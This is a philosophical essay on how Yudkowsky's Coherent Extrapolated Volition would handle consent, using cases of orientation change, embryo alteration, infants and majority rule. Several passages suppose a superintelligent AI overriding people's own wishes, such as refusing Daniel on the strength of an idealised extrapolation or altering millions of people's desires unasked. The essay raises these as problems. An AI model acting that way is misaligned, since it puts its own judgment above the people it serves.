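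Consent is often doubtful too. *Conversion Therapy Exposure and Elevated Cardiovascular Disease Risk* covers 72 people who had gone through efforts to change their orientation or gender identity. When asked who had tried to change them, 27 said it was their own choice and 39 named a parent or caregiver. They were just under 13 on average when the efforts began, so even some of those who chose it may not have validly consented. Fifty-four of the 72 said the experience had affected them negatively, and 18 said it had affected them positively.

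For Daniel and Eli, then, "knew more" gives a fairly clear answer about today's methods. These methods are unlikely to give them what they want and may leave them worse off.

It is harder to say how many people would want a treatment that worked. Lefevor and colleagues didn't ask participants about a hypothetical treatment, but they did measure how much participants wished to be exclusively heterosexual, on a scale from 1 to 6. In 2022, those who were trying to change averaged 3.7 and the others 2.0. This is weak evidence about consent, because the sample came from a single church and because agreeing that it is unfair to be attracted to one's own sex is different from deciding to change. Someone might wish they had been born straight and still refuse to become straight at forty, when they already have a partner.

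### Daniel and his town

More information might change Daniel's mind about the imaginary treatment. Perhaps he doesn't know that his sister would stand by him, or that he could easily find work in a friendlier city. But suppose he knows all this and still asks for it, because his parents and farm are in the town and he doesn't want to leave.

The clause "had grown up farther together" could make a much larger difference. Yudkowsky wants the AI to model people's influence on one another partly for accuracy and partly to include the social forces that make people nicer. He adds that CEV may exclude some cultural influences as not worth extrapolating, such as the most appealing trash-talk TV show.

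In Daniel's case, an accurate extrapolation could differ from a nice one. An accurate forecast of the next few years in his town would include the jokes and sermons that make him want to be straight. If the AI instead extrapolated the town until its people had outgrown their prejudice, a Daniel who grew up there would have no reason to ask for the treatment.

An AI that used the kinder extrapolation might refuse Daniel's request on the ground that he wouldn't really want to be straight. But the actual Daniel still has to live among his neighbours as they are. This is a version of the conditional fallacy, because the extrapolation removes his reason for asking only within the model.

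In Ruth's case, it helped to ask what her idealised self would want for the actual Ruth. If the AI asks the same question about Daniel, it has to specify the social conditions separately for his idealised self and his actual self, because the idealised Daniel may have formed his values in a different society from the one the actual Daniel has to live in.

| Where the adviser formed his values | Where Daniel will live | Likely advice |
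|---|---|---|
| Hostile town | Hostile town | Take the treatment |
| Hostile town | Town without stigma | Probably don't bother, unless he has absorbed the town's contempt |
| Town without stigma | Hostile town | Unclear |
| Town without stigma | Town without stigma | No reason to take it |

CEV seems to need the advice in the third row, since it idealises the person who judges but has to act in the world as it is. This advice is also the hardest to predict. An adviser who had never felt ashamed of being gay might tell Daniel to keep his orientation and leave town. But he might also think of orientation as being like hair colour and see no harm in changing it to get some peace. Some gay people value their orientation partly because of what they and others went through to live openly, and an adviser from a town without stigma might not share that attachment.

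Political philosophers draw a related distinction between *ideal theory*, which asks what a fully just society would be like, and *non-ideal theory*, which asks how to improve the society we have. *Sexual Reorientation in Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory* (Delmas and Aas 2018) applies this distinction to changing orientation. CEV combines the two oddly, since it may ask people from something like a just society what to do in an unjust one.

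A superintelligence could also try to change the town. It could protect Daniel from violence, make sure he never lost a job for being gay, and argue with his neighbours. That seems better than changing Daniel, but it won't make the neighbours like him. If the AI directly changed the neighbours' values, it would raise the same problem for more people, because they would probably refuse the change.

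### Sour grapes

One reason to distrust Daniel's request is that his circumstances produced it. The social theorist Jon Elster used the term *adaptive preferences* for cases like Aesop's fox, who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox adjusts what he wants to what he can get, without noticing. Elster contrasted this with deliberately shaping one's desires, which he thought compatible with autonomy.

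By that contrast, a gay man who gradually persuades himself that he never wanted a husband has an adaptive preference. Daniel doesn't, because he knows what he wants and has decided that he would be better off wanting something else. Other writers use the term more broadly, for preferences formed under unjust or restricted conditions, and Daniel's request fits that description. Something is wrong when a man gives up the chance of loving another man because his neighbours have made it too hard. But the neighbours are responsible for that, and it doesn't follow that Daniel's decision isn't his own.

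Suppose the AI tests for adaptive preferences by adding the missing option and checking whether the person still has the same preference. Daniel lacks the option of living openly and in peace in his own town. If he had it, he wouldn't ask for the treatment, so his request fails the test.

The same test causes trouble for people who have come to accept their orientation. About three-quarters of Lefevor and colleagues' sample had tried to change at some point, but in 2022 only 14% (43 people) were trying or had recently stopped. In 2024, only 16 of those 43 were still trying or had recently stopped. Lefevor and colleagues suggest that trying to change may be a typical stage for people who grow up in a conservative religion. This is weaker evidence than it looks that Daniel would drop his request as he matured, because these people only had methods that don't appear to work, and some may have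 stopped wanting to change for the fox's reason.

Their acceptance would probably pass the test in many cases, because by now they have partners, friends and lives they value for other reasons. But nobody has run the test. An AI that discounted Daniel's wish to be straight as adaptive, but trusted other people's acceptance without testing it, would be relying on a view about which preference was healthier rather than on the test. That view may well be right.

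A model that includes the real social conditions can still idealise other things. *When is Non-Ideal Theory Too Ideal?* makes this criticism of non-ideal theory, using work on adaptive preferences as its example. An AI might accurately model the prejudice in Daniel's town but wrongly assume that he has the money to leave.

### Eli's religion

*Brave New Love* (Earp, Sandberg and Savulescu, 2014) considers whether advances in neuroscience and genetics might one day allow "high-tech" conversion therapies. Its central case is a student at a yeshiva, a school for studying Jewish religious texts, whose attraction to men gets in the way of his spiritual goals. Eli is in the same position.

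The clause "were more the people we wished we were" supports Eli's request better than Daniel's. Daniel would happily stay gay if people left him alone. Eli identifies with his religious aims and experiences his attractions as an obstacle to them, much as Enoch's anxious patient does his fear of needles.

The "knew more" condition might undo this. If Eli wants to be straight only because he believes God forbids sex between men, the AI has to decide whether that belief is true before it can say what a better-informed Eli would want. Like Fred's hope of losing his hatred, Eli's wish might outlast that belief if he most wants to marry a woman and raise children in the community he grew up in.

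Eli's beliefs may also conflict. Lefevor and colleagues asked people how far they agreed with statements that described being LGBTQ+ as a welcome part of God's plan, and with others that described it as a fault. On a scale from 1 to 5, those who were trying to change averaged 3.6 for the welcoming statements, about the same as everyone else, and 2.6 for the disapproving ones, compared with 1.7 for everyone else. If Eli is like them, further study could strengthen either set of beliefs.

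To apply the phrase "had grown up farther together", the AI needs to know whom Eli would grow up with. Fifty more years among his present teachers might confirm his request, but if his tradition spent those years in argument with the rest of humanity, its members might come to read their texts differently, and Eli might then feel no conflict. The actual Eli could reply that a tradition that had changed that much was no longer the one he wanted to be faithful to. He might also be the sort of person who would have led the change.

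His religious aims give him another reason to avoid current methods. *Conversion practices in Aotearoa New Zealand* lists loss of faith among the harms that earlier studies identified. Someone who tries to change for the sake of his religion may lose his faith without changing his attractions.

### When one person's choice affects others

Earp and colleagues call for legal and procedural safeguards to protect children from high-tech conversion. They reject coercion but think that, in rare cases and under strict conditions, a consenting adult might permissibly change his orientation. In the student's case, they think his welfare could justify helping him even if his suffering comes from homophobic norms he has absorbed. The case for letting him choose is strong. Explaining to Eli where his distress came from may do nothing to relieve it, and if others refuse to help him in order to resist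 prejudice, he bears the burden of their resistance.

Vierra and Earp (2015), in *Born this way?*, support President Obama's call for a ban on psychotherapy aimed at changing young people's sexual orientation or gender identity. They also warn that a high-tech version of such therapy could undermine gay rights.

Delmas (2014), in *Three Harms of “Conversion” Therapy*, replies to Earp and colleagues that just giving people an option can harm them. She argues that, at present, the most persuasive reason for respecting gay people in an oppressive society is that they can't control their orientation. If a treatment existed, that reason would no longer hold, and relatives and clergy could press people to take it. Those who declined would also have to explain why. Delmas quotes Gerald Dworkin's observation that once a person knows he has a choice, his failure to choose counts against him.

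Her remaining objection is that when many people make the same choice, each because it is best for her in oppressive circumstances, the combined result can be worse for the group. She takes this idea, "oppression by choice", from Ann Cudd, who developed it for women's decisions to leave the workforce and look after their children.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Let x be the share of gay people in a town who have taken the treatment. For most gay people there, staying gay is worth 6 − 4x. The value falls as x rises because those who remain gay face more hostility. For the 30% with especially hostile families, staying gay is worth 4 − 4x. Life after the treatment is worth 5 to everybody.

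Before anyone takes the treatment, x = 0, so the 30% prefer taking it (5 to 4) and the others prefer staying gay (6 to 5). But once the 30% have taken it, staying gay is worth only 6 − 1.2 = 4.8 to the others, so they take it too. 30% of the group have then gained a point and 70% have lost one. The average has fallen from 5.4 to 5, although nobody forced anyone.

An AI extrapolating these people would get different answers depending on which question it asked. If it held everyone else's choices fixed at the end of the process and asked each person whether they wanted the treatment, everyone would say yes. If it asked whether they wanted the treatment to exist at all, 70% would say no. Both answers would be accurate, and neither would change if people knew more or thought faster.

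Delmas concludes that nobody should develop the treatment, because the harms "dwarf" the possible benefits to individuals. She doesn't measure either, and their sizes matter. If the 30% in the example gained three points each instead of one, the average would rise. A critic could also reply to her point about control that people can change their religion, and many societies still protect religious minorities. She could answer that gay people in a hostile society can't wait for it to accept that argument.

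Delmas's argument applies, as she says, to societies that stigmatise gay people. In a society without stigma, nobody would press Leo or Eli to convert or demand that Joan explain why she hadn't. Extrapolating to such a society therefore removes both Delmas's objection and Daniel's reason for asking. An AI weighing Daniel's request against the harm to others has to consider both in the same society. If it dismissed his request by assuming a society without stigma, but counted the harm in the actual one, it would be choosing its assumptions to fit the answer.

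### Joan says no

Like Ruth with the singing treatment, Joan refuses treatment now but would approve of it later. Learning how content she would be needn't change her mind. She doesn't wish she were straight, so her ideals give the AI no reason to treat her either.

Growing up farther together could supply one. If the AI extrapolated Joan through fifty years in Daniel's town, her neighbours might wear her down until she wanted the treatment. The AI would be counting their pressure as her own wish. If it left the stigma out, the extrapolated Joan might care less about her orientation and not mind whether the AI changed it. In either version, the extrapolated Joan could be more willing to accept the change than Joan is, for reasons unrelated to whether Joan is making a mistake.

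Joan's neighbor might be a straight woman who would be just as content if she became a lesbian, and who also refuses treatment. Hardly anyone in the town would think that her future contentment justified treating her. If they thought Joan's future contentment justified treating Joan, they would be relying on a preference for heterosexuality, since the two women would be equally content. An AI can check its own verdict in the same way, by reversing the direction of the change and seeing whether the verdict stays the same.

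### Leo wants more

Leo asks to add a sexual attraction. He loves a close male friend in every way except sexually, and he wishes he could love him in that way too. After the treatment he would still be attracted to women, so his later self would keep more of the perspective from which he now judges. He can't know beforehand what the new attraction would be like, but people take that kind of risk with many experiences they choose.

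If Leo learned exactly how the town treats bisexual men, he might withdraw his request. In an extrapolation without stigma, he would probably want the treatment more. An AI that removed stigma from both men's extrapolations would therefore turn Daniel down and encourage Leo. Daniel could fairly ask why the town's hostility counts as a distortion in one case and why nobody consulted him about leaving it out.

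The same extrapolation might also favour changes that nobody has requested. O'Shea, in *Sexual Desire and Structural Injustice*, argues that sexual desirability can be a matter of political justice, and expects critics to accuse him of licensing political meddling. Suppose humanity, extrapolated without its prejudices, agreed with him and wished its attractions were wider. Most people's satisfaction with their current attractions might then look like an adaptive preference, formed in a culture that treats some people as less desirable than others. An AI that acted on the extrapolated wish would alter the desires of millions of people, most of whom would be as startled as Joan's neighbour. Unlike Leo, they would not have asked for the treatment, even if the AI predicted that they would ask for it in a kinder world.

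## Who answers for people genetically changed before they could be asked?

An embryo can't ask for treatment, as Leo can, or refuse it, as Joan can. If parents or an AI alter its genes, the person it becomes won't be able to give her opinion for years, and by then the alteration may have shaped how she judges it.

The question is simpler when an adult changes her own body. Suppose Ruth is offered gene therapy to strengthen her lungs. She may regret accepting it, but she already has preferences to judge it by, she can turn it down, and most of the consequences fall on her. In *The principle of genomic liberty*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2025) defends a legal right for parents to choose their children's genomes. One reader replied that when the person already exists, the right should belong to that person, and that parents make early decisions for children who will later be entitled to decide such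 things for themselves.

That makes parents something like trustees, but with very little evidence of what the child would want. When Ruth arrived at hospital unconscious, the surgeon could ask what she cared about, but an embryo doesn't care about anything yet. Asking whether it would consent can only mean asking whether the person it becomes would consent, and the answer may depend on what the parents do to it.

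### A child designed to be grateful

Suppose a couple who farm a remote island want a daughter who will stay there. A clinic offers to alter an embryo so that the child will prefer familiar places and people and be pleased to be that way. They accept, and at thirty their daughter, Mara, has never left the island. She knows about the alteration and thanks her parents for it.

Mara's thanks would be good evidence that island life is good for her if she would probably have complained about a bad life. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance that island life is good for a given child, by some standard other than the child's own approval. Among unaltered children who grow up there, 90% of those the life suits later say they are glad, and so do 30% of those it doesn't suit. If one of these children says she is glad, the chance that the life is good for her rises to 75%.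 But the alteration makes nearly everyone glad, say 99% of those the life suits and 98% of those it doesn't. Mara's thanks then raise the chance from 50% to only 50.3%. A complaint would lower it to 33%, but hardly anyone like her will complain.

One could reply that everybody's opinions come from genes and upbringing that they didn't choose. That's true, but usually nobody picked the genes for their tendency to produce approval. Mara's parents did. Her approval is also worth more if it still responds to how her life goes. If she complains about a cruel employer or a leaking roof, her satisfaction with the island tells us something, whereas a woman who would be content anywhere tells us nothing about the island. (Someone who thinks a good life just is one that the person approves of will see no problem here, but then has no objection to making people approve of anything.)

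Extrapolation doesn't obviously help. Yudkowsky writes that it must climb "from the foothills of your current self", and whoever alters an embryo chooses that starting point. A Mara who knew more and thought faster might come to resent the design, or might find better arguments for staying at home. Her parents could also have chosen her wishes about what sort of person to be, which CEV uses to correct her other wishes.

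Benson-Tilsen relies on children's later testimony to keep parents' choices in check. If many children with a chosen trait say they would strongly prefer not to have it, other parents, clinics and perhaps the state can respond. For this reason, Benson-Tilsen allows the law to ban alterations that permanently stop people from communicating their state of mind, such as making a child so obedient that she is unable to say anything she hasn't been told to say.

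This exception doesn't cover Mara, because she can describe her state of mind well and is sincere. Another exception, for alterations that remove a core part of human nature, might cover her if she had no curiosity at all, since Benson-Tilsen lists curiosity as an example. It probably wouldn't cover a milder alteration that left her curious about birds but indifferent to the mainland.

Benson-Tilsen thinks blind parents should be legally free to have a blind child by altering its genes, but that nobody should be allowed to blind a living child. One reason given is that a sighted person may approve of being sighted and a blind person of being blind, but someone blinded by another person will not approve. In the discussion beneath the article, a reader asked whether it would then be permissible to blind a newborn. The newborn would grow up with no memory of seeing and might approve of blindness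 as readily as someone whose parents had altered an embryo, so later approval can't distinguish the two cases. Benson-Tilsen's other reason, that the law should protect existing people first, does distinguish them, because the newborn already exists. The reader thought the law should protect future people equally.

The same reader doubted that people blind from birth can judge blindness, since they have never seen. That doubt also applies to sighted people, who have never been blind from birth. Ruth had this difficulty with the quiet life, except that she could say what she thought before the change.

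### What can anyone presume?

Habermas (2003), in *The Future of Human Nature*, offers a stricter rule. He worries about actions that run one way between generations, "for which no one can be called to account". A daughter can quarrel with her parents about how they brought her up, and sometimes persuade them or outgrow what they taught her, but she can't contest or outgrow a genetic change in the same way. Habermas thinks this could stop her from regarding herself as the author of her own life.

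Habermas therefore asks anyone who alters an embryo to treat it as a doctor treats a patient whose consent matters. Since the embryo can't answer, they must be able to presume that the future person would agree. He thinks we can presume this for changes that prevent clear and serious harms, such as incurable disease, but not for improvements. Under this rule, a clinic may prevent a fatal childhood illness in Mara's embryo, but may not make her fond of the island.

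The limit makes sense because an embryo has no commitments to consult. Enoch's doctors could respect an unconscious patient's deepest commitments, but people deciding for an embryo can rely only on what practically anyone would want, whatever else that person turned out to care about.

That reasoning may allow more than Habermas wants, though. Metapsychology's review of *The Future of Human Nature* objects that consenting to better memory, intelligence or strength seems as rational as consenting to the prevention of disease. Such enhancements are useful for almost any plan of life. If presumed consent means "practically anybody would want this", a better memory seems to qualify. Habermas could answer that some people value an ordinary mind, or dislike having talents someone else chose. But some people also refuse medical treatment, and he doesn't think this prevents us from presuming consent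 to a cure.

When consent can't be presumed, Habermas's rule leaves the embryo alone. Not intervening is a sensible default between strangers, but parents can't raise a child by holding back whenever they are unsure she would agree. Once a safe alteration exists, declining it is also a decision about her life, and she may later ask them about it.

People disagree even about which conditions are clear harms. In a group discussion quoted beneath Benson-Tilsen's article, one participant said some deaf couples are disappointed when their child can hear. Two participants said they knew of nobody in the blind community who wanted to pass on blindness. Benson-Tilsen is undecided about whether deaf parents should choose deafness for a child, and accepts that someone might condemn the choice because the child never consented. But that would be a moral objection, and *The principle of genomic liberty*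 is a proposal about law. Under the proposal, parents could legally make the choice, and others could still tell them it was wrong.

### The open future

Another approach is to consider what the child will need to decide for herself later. In 1980 the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a "right to an open future". A baby can't yet exercise some rights, such as choosing a career or a religion, but adults must protect them until she can. Parents violate such a right in advance if they close off too many of her options before she is old enough to choose.

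This avoids guessing what she will want, but it has awkward results for ordinary parents. The review in Metapsychology gives the example of parents who put a very young child through years of intensive tennis practice and leave her unprepared for anything else. If genetic alterations are wrong because they close a child's future, this training looks wrong too, and the reviewer reports that Habermas agrees. He may well be right about the tennis, but nearly everything parents do closes some options, even teaching a child one language rather than another, so someone has to decide which options matter.

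Mara's case raises a different problem. She has every option an unaltered islander has, including the ferry that leaves twice a week, but her parents arranged for her never to want to take it. Her future is open if that requires only abilities and legal freedoms, but not if it also requires a fair chance of wanting to use them. The second reading seems closer to the purpose of the right to an open future, which was to let the child decide. It is also more demanding, because parents pass on tastes to their children all the time and usually hope to.

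### Gold from the sky

In a 1999 paper on "wrongful life", the legal claim that someone's existence can be an injury to them, Seana Shiffrin gives a reason to treat harms and benefits differently. A rescuer may break an unconscious man's arm without asking if she has to do so to save him from a worse injury, but not to give him an extraordinary memory, even if the memory is worth far more to him than an unbroken arm.

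In Shiffrin's best-known example, a rich man who has no other way of reaching his neighbours drops gold bars on their island from a plane. He tries not to hit anybody, but one bar breaks a man's arm. The injured man keeps the gold and admits he is better off overall. He may still reasonably think the rich man wronged him, because nobody asked whether he would risk injury for the gold.

Curing an embryo's disease is like the rescue, and improving its memory is like the gold. Any alteration that risks injury would therefore need to prevent something worse. A strict version of this requirement might forbid having children at all. The argument is much weaker if a superintelligence can improve an embryo without risk, because then there is no harm to justify. Habermas would still object, since his complaint is about who designed the child.

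Shiffrin also describes lasting harm, roughly, as a condition that sets a person's will against what she has to live through, as chronic pain does. Mara's parents shaped her will to fit the life they had planned, so she has no such conflict. An AI that looked only for this kind of harm could avoid it by changing people's wishes to fit whatever circumstances it found convenient.

### Choosing a child and changing one

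Suppose that instead of altering an embryo, Mara's parents make ten, choose one for its natural tendency towards contentment at home, and implant it. This Mara may be just like the altered one, but her position is different because her parents changed nothing about her.

Julian Savulescu and Guy Kahane argued in 2009 that couples have a significant moral reason to select whichever possible child can expect the most well-being. If one embryo can expect seventy healthy years and another eighty, and they are otherwise alike, the parents should choose the second. Nobody's consent is at issue, because the choice doesn't make the second child healthier than she would have been, and the first child never exists. For Mara, the result depends on what well-being is. If it is satisfaction with one's life, the contented embryo has a good chance of being selected. If it is what an idealised Mara would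 want for herself, the parents must again consult wishes that depend on their choice.

Benson-Tilsen accepts Savulescu and Kahane's moral principle but opposes writing it into law, because people have different ideas of a good life. That objection would also apply to an AI that chose embryos for everyone according to a single idea of a good life.

Selection leads to what Derek Parfit called the *non-identity problem*. Suppose the parents pick an embryo that will become a deaf child, Hanna, over one that would become a hearing child. Then:

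1. A choice harms Hanna only if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been.
2. If her parents had chosen the other embryo, Hanna would never have existed.
3. Her life is well worth living, so existing hasn't left her worse off.
4. So the choice didn't harm her, even if it seems objectionable.

The second step rests on the idea that someone who developed from a different egg and sperm would have been somebody else. McMahan, in *Compensation for Wrongful Life*, cites Parfit for this idea when discussing parents who could have avoided a child's condition only by conceiving at another time. MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching handout *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm’* illustrates the difficulty with the case of Jimmy, who has a painful and untreatable condition that he could not have been born without. Is he entitled to compensation,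 even though he could not have had a healthy life?

Non-identity also makes a selected child's approval weak evidence that she approves of the trait she was selected for. If Hanna is glad to be alive, she will say she is glad that her parents chose her embryo, because she would not otherwise exist. She will give this answer even if no one has tampered with her mind, and it doesn't show that she is glad to be deaf.

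If the parents had instead altered an embryo that would have become a hearing Hanna, she could say "I would have heard music", and the first step would count in her favour. Non-identity therefore protects selection much more clearly than alteration, but the line between them isn't sharp. Parents may create an embryo in a clinic only because they want to alter it, when they would otherwise have conceived at home and had a different child. Benson-Tilsen mostly has in mind changes made before there is an embryo, and without those changes the same egg and sperm might never have combined. If a clinic rewrote enough of an embryo's genome, it might also be hard to say that the same person would have developed without the changes.

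There are two ways to keep some objection to Hanna's selection. One is to reject the first step, as Shiffrin's account does. On that account, if pain sets Jimmy's will against his life, he is harmed, and no comparison to a healthier Jimmy is needed. The other is to appeal to the parents' responsibility. In *When is Birth Unfair to the Child?*, Steinbock and McClamrock (1994) conclude that children can rarely meet the strict conditions for a wrongful-life claim under Feinberg's theory of harm. They instead suggest a principle of parental responsibility, under which it can be wrong to have a child in extremely bad conditions. Parents can then be answerable for a choice even if the child couldn't show that another choice would have been better for her.

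### An infant extrapolated alone

A baby has a mind to extrapolate, but that may not help much. Yudkowsky discusses infants to explain why CEV starts with humanity as a whole instead of granting each individual their own extrapolated wish. He points out that a six-month-old's mind contains no plan to become an ordinary adult, and that this plan comes from the child's genes and parents. If an AI made the infant smarter and followed only the infant's own wishes, it might produce a super-infant with enormous abilities and a baby's concerns. The infant might lack the moral and social complexity even to want what adults would call rescue. Yudkowsky has the same worry about people with Alzheimer's disease or brain damage.

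Yudkowsky thinks that sending infants down this path would mean following a philosophical argument to a disastrous conclusion. Under CEV, the extrapolated volition of the wider population would decide. It might define a range of acceptable starting minds and require any mind outside the range to grow into it. A six-year-old, for example, might have to become an eighteen-year-old before deciding where to go next. Whether the eighteen-year-old could then choose to become six again is, for Yudkowsky, a separate question.

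Yudkowsky also gives the individualist's reply. Some people may care so much about individual rights that they would give every infant a private universe, whatever the majority wanted. A civilisation used to far stranger minds might ask what is wrong with super-infants and who we are to judge them. Perhaps everyone will one day condemn Yudkowsky for letting a majority overrule an infant's free will. He answers that, if so, the majority of extrapolated volitions will correct his mistake, "with no harm done". An AI that started with separate individuals would have settled the matter in advance, and he thinks a collective arrangement could never replace that one.

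This is a good reason to start with the collective, but the majority isn't impartial about how infants should grow up. Its members are all former infants whom adults turned into ordinary humans, and they are mostly glad about it. Super-infants would presumably be glad about their upbringing too. Both groups' approval has the same weakness as Mara's.

An infant has few wishes to overrule, which favours Yudkowsky's view. She wants milk, company and warmth, but she has no wish about who should decide what she becomes, so bringing her up doesn't override a refusal like Joan's. The AI would have to create most of the super-infant's wishes before it could treat them as the infant's own.

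The power Yudkowsky gives the majority is still alarming. He concedes that if 80% of extrapolated humanity turned out to be selfish, it might vote to make the other 20% grow up selfish as well. Babies would be easier to change, because they have no settled character to resist it. His remaining safeguard is a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve it or stop the AI. He imagines this judge, who would also have grown up in the usual way, confronted with weeping parents who have lost their infants to the individualist plan, along with wise-sounding justifications for it.

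### Infants in, future people out

CEV gives infants some weight even though they can't settle their own case. Arbital explains why the procedure should extrapolate very young children along with everyone else alive. Ignoring powerless people who are alive seems nastier than ignoring the dead, and these children will have to live in the future the AI shapes. Their relatives might also take offence if the AI left them out. "Everyone now alive" is also a simple boundary that people could agree on without fighting.

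People who don't exist yet get no such weight. Arbital makes no separate argument about them, but two of its reasons for leaving out animals and the dead also apply. Future people can't protest or withdraw political support, and living people's extrapolated volitions can decide to include them later. The 2004 essay adds that although future people may number in the trillions or more, those alive now "carry the seed complexity" from which the future grows. Yudkowsky thinks some key decisions rightly belong to the living, though later generations may rethink them.

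The argument from living in the future also applies to a child born next year. A commenter on Arbital's page imagines Evelyn, who has many children and wants the AI to give weight to the people who would have existed in future generations. But which people come to exist depends on what the AI does, so it would have to assume a decision before it could consult them. If it counted whoever its plan would create, it could win approval by creating people who liked the plan, and a thousand Maras would outvote a hundred restless islanders. Counting only people who are already alive prevents the AI from gaining approval this way.

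The boundary is unclear in some cases. Arbital would include cryonics patients, people frozen after death in the hope of revival, if an AI could retrieve their minds. It doesn't mention embryos in a clinic's freezer. An embryo has no mind to extrapolate, so to count it, someone would have to choose which version of the person it might become to use. A baby counts in full if she is born the day before the AI starts, but depends on other people's concern for her if she is born the day after.

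### The same embryo and the same infant

Suppose an AI must decide whether to alter Mara's embryo for contentment, and whether to let a six-month-old follow her extrapolated wishes and become a super-infant. Of the writers discussed below, only Yudkowsky considered such an AI. The other answers extend views developed for parents, doctors and lawmakers.

| Rule the AI follows | Alter the embryo? | Let the infant become a super-infant? |
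|---|---|---|
| Presume consent only to preventing clear harm | No | No, if never growing up is a clear harm |
| Keep the child's future open | Probably not | No |
| Never risk harm just to give a benefit | No, unless the alteration is free of risk | No, if the change carries any risk |
| Choose the best expected life | Yes, if contentment makes her life go best | Yes, if a super-infant's life goes best |
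| Let parents choose genomes | Yes, if they ask and no exception applies | No answer, since her genome isn't at issue |
| Extrapolate each individual alone | No answer, since an embryo wants nothing | Yes |
| Extrapolate living humanity together | Only if people's volitions agree on it | Probably not, on Yudkowsky's guess |

The rule that lets parents choose their children's genes doesn't support an AI making that choice itself. *The principle of genomic liberty* protects parents against the state, and explicitly doesn't protect a state that designs its own children. An AI acting for all of humanity is more like a state than a parent in this respect.

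CEV could adopt any of these rules if people's extrapolated volitions agreed on one. If they didn't agree about Mara, the AI would do nothing, which isn't neutral either, because in practice it would leave the decision to her parents, who could still order the alteration from the clinic.

The AI could at least help people wait rather than alter the embryo. Mara could grow up unaltered, and if she later wished she were more content on the island, she could ask for the change herself. One of Benson-Tilsen's readers notes that gene therapy for existing people would have fifteen or twenty years to improve before an altered embryo became an adult. Gene therapy may never be able to change every trait, because some form while the brain is growing. But waiting would leave many of these decisions to the person herself, as an adult. No one can postpone decisions about a six-month-old in the same way,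 because feeding her, talking to her and leaving her alone will all affect who she becomes.

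## Can different people's preferences about consent be combined?

For extrapolated humanity to decide about Mara's embryo, the AI needs a way to combine billions of volitions into one decision. Many of those volitions will conflict over who should have a say. Some people will want parents to choose freely, and others will want nobody to alter an embryo except to prevent disease.

People's wishes about how they themselves are treated are often easy to combine. If Ruth wants surgeons to ask her before operating and her brother would rather they went ahead without asking him, they can ask Ruth and not her brother. Combining wishes is harder when one action affects everybody. Suppose an AI ended ageing. It could exempt anyone who objected, but they would then grow old in a world where hardly anyone else did. It is also harder when people have wishes about how others are treated, as Joan's neighbours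 do.

### How CEV combines volitions

CEV counts the strength and clarity of people's wishes as well as how many people hold them. For Yudkowsky, strength can come from a more settled philosophy or from stronger feelings. A minor, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, unmuddled preference held by 10%. He gives no formula, but if the AI multiplied the number of people by the strength of their preference, the 10% would win whenever their preference was more than six times as strong.

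Counting how strongly people hold their preferences should often help those who refuse something, because they usually care more about their own bodies and minds than onlookers do. But enough onlookers can still outweigh them. If Joan cares a thousand times as much about keeping her orientation as each of her neighbours does about changing it, two thousand neighbours would outweigh her. Giving muddled preferences less weight could also hurt the patient who would resent both being asked whether she wants her diagnosis and not being asked. Her objection would count for less because it is inconsistent, even though she is the person it concerns.

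Where volitions don't cohere, the AI should leave things alone. Arbital gives the example of people who all want to avoid destruction by an AI that makes paperclips, but who like different pizza toppings. A friendly AI would protect them from the paperclip maker but wouldn't interfere with the toppings, which works because people can then choose their own. But not interfering is no more neutral for Ruth than it was for Mara, because if humanity disagrees about whether surgeons may overrule her, whoever runs the hospital will decide.

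Arbital more readily allows picking a winner when only one action is possible. If two people ask for juice and you can bring only one kind, you should look for a kind they both like. If there isn't one, you could look for a kind that one person likes and the other doesn't much mind, and toss a coin to decide who wins. A coin toss is a reasonable way to choose juice, but it wouldn't entitle a surgeon to operate on someone who had refused.

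Yudkowsky expects extrapolated people to agree more than actual people do, because some disagreements rest on factual mistakes, poor reasoning or impulses that people would like to outgrow. He also points out that hostile wishes tend to cancel out, as with Catholics and Protestants in Belfast who hate each other, while the wishes of people who love everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up. This is a fairly good reason to expect agreement against cruelty, but a weaker reason to expect agreement about consent, since people who love each other often disagree about when to interfere.

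These rules for combining preferences could also change. Yudkowsky took them out of the core of the proposal because the need for compromise might make them too hard to change, and he suggested that a sufficiently strong win should be able to rewrite the whole procedure. Joan's strong refusal might count heavily at first, then stop counting once the rules were rewritten.

A month after the essay, Yudkowsky (2004) explained in a mailing-list message, *Re: Collective Volition: Wanting vs Doing*, that the procedure determines what extrapolated humankind would *decide*, which is a broader question than what it would want. An AI that only tried to satisfy people's wishes might alter people to make them easier to satisfy. He wanted the AI to treat its decisions as an approximation of humanity's. If it succeeds, no outsider is imposing anything on humanity. This does not answer Joan's complaint,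 which was not about outsiders, because a decision by humanity about Joan is almost entirely a decision by other people.

### Yudkowsky and the libertarian

Yudkowsky guesses that most people might accept some effects without consent. This fits his view of what makes life worth living, in which the possibility of such effects is "a deep fundamental of human existence". On this view, if the majority might interfere with you, you have a reason to pay attention to where humanity is going rather than live in a cave. He also allows that the majority might fear its own power so much that it forbids even the smallest unwanted touch.

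People often affect each other in ways nobody agreed to. A novelist unsettles a reader's faith, and a new bakery puts an old one out of business. A theory of consent like Renzo's already allows for this, because consent is needed only where someone has a claim to waive, and the old baker has no claim against competition. So the value of living among people who can surprise us doesn't show that anyone may alter our bodies or minds without our consent.

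A reader, Christian Rovner, was uncomfortable with how much power CEV gave the majority. Yudkowsky asked whether Rovner wanted a small minority's idea of an inalienable right to have power over him. Rovner answered that he wanted people to have that power only over themselves. Yudkowsky replied that this would build an individualist arrangement into the AI from the start. When Rovner said that libertarians don't impose their will on others, Yudkowsky told him to go one step further and not impose libertarianism on humankind.

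This reply is clever, but it treats two different kinds of imposition as equivalent. Rovner's rule would stop people from controlling one another, whereas a collective decision could let some people control others who never agreed to it. Yudkowsky acknowledges that this is a real moral question, and says that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to design a procedure that allows coercion. He had once been the strictest kind of libertarian. He came to think that removing every effect that people hadn't consented to would also remove much of human nature, including some of the good parts, and he was no longer sure enough to decide for everyone.

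Yudkowsky's main argument for a collective procedure is the one he used about infants, that an individual arrangement could never turn into a collective one. He calls the passage from collective to individual a "one-way hatch". If humanity's combined volition is for everyone to have a separate domain, it can rewrite the AI to provide that. If the AI starts by following each person's volition separately, nobody has the authority to redesign the system that divides people up and governs how they interact. The programmers would have to get that system right the first time, including its definition of an individual and whether chimpanzees qualify. He says he would start with individuals if the hatch opened only the other way.

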